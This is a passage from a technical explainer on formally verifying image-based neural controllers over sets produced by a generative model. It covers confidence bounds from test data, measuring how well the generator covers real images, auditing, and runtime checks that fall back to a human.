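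Therefore, no method can establish a bound below 1/n with 95% confidence from n real inputs alone, unless f has no violations anywhere. A proof about generated images doesn't change this, because the added input can lie outside the set that the proof covers. To get below 1/n, the engineer has to assume something about P, such as a limit on the density ratio. A verified bound of one in a million on Q(U) therefore can't be presented as a bound on P(U).

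### What the generator still adds

Coverage data can serve many networks and properties, because the miss rate depends on the generator, the latent region and r, but not on f. Once measured, it applies to every network that a verifier can prove safe over that set. With direct testing, 100 networks that share a test set need 100 separate bounds. For 95% confidence in all of them at once, the engineer must replace 3/n with about 7.6/n.

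That saving is modest, but the coverage bound also stays valid when a team keeps retraining f, while direct testing would then need new photographs. The bound would hold even if the team had trained f on the held-out images.

Coverage data also don't need labels, which helps when labelling is expensive and the property depends on the correct answer. Direct tests don't need labels either when the property concerns only the network's output, such as a limit on how sharply a drone may turn. When the property depends on the correct answer, a generator for 7s can supply the label, but a real image within r of a generated 7 might still be a 1. The engineer has to check the real label or assume that the true answer never changes within that distance, which is reasonable for a small r and doubtful for a large one.

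Verification can also uncover failures too rare to appear in a test set. If an input that causes a failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 held-out images have only a 1% chance of including it. If the generator can produce such an input, a verifier that searches the whole latent region must either find one or fail to complete the proof. The engineer can confirm the failure by running f, without trusting any estimate of P. Sampling takes little computation and also finds many failures. Akinwande and colleagues report that randomly chosen starting states and latents revealed most of the failing journeys in their braking experiments. Only the verifier could show that the remaining cells contained none.

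For a control loop, a proof over generated images can be more useful than a large number of test runs. Katz and colleagues simulated the taxiing aircraft from nine starting positions with both real and generated images, and it reached the centre of the runway every time. Those runs sampled only some trajectories, while their proof covers every possible trajectory for every image in the generated set. The uncertainty therefore shifts from how the controller behaves to how well the generator covers real images.

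A stated input model is also easier to audit than a test set. The 3/n rule assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and the result doesn't show when this stops being true. If a car starts to operate at dusk and the generator's latent is the altitude of the sun, the engineer can see immediately whether the proof included dusk. The engineer can then measure coverage again on new images without repeating the proof. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera, so these checks are still necessary.

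An audit is more useful when it assesses each image than when it gives a single score. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) argues that divergences combine different kinds of generator error into one number, and proposes metrics that assess individual samples. With the coverage inequality, each miss is a particular photograph, so an engineer can see whether the generator lacks wet roads or blurs the lane markings.

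The same check can run while the system is in use. For each new image, an encoder proposes a latent vector, and the system measures how far the decoded image is from the real one. If the distance is at most r and the latent vector lies in the verified region, the proof applies to that image, regardless of P. Otherwise, the system can slow down or hand over to a person. This is useful only for properties that the system can't check from the output alone, such as whether an estimated distance to an obstacle is correct. The miss rate indicates how often the system would have to slow down or hand over, and a poor generator leads to more interruptions instead of a false guarantee.
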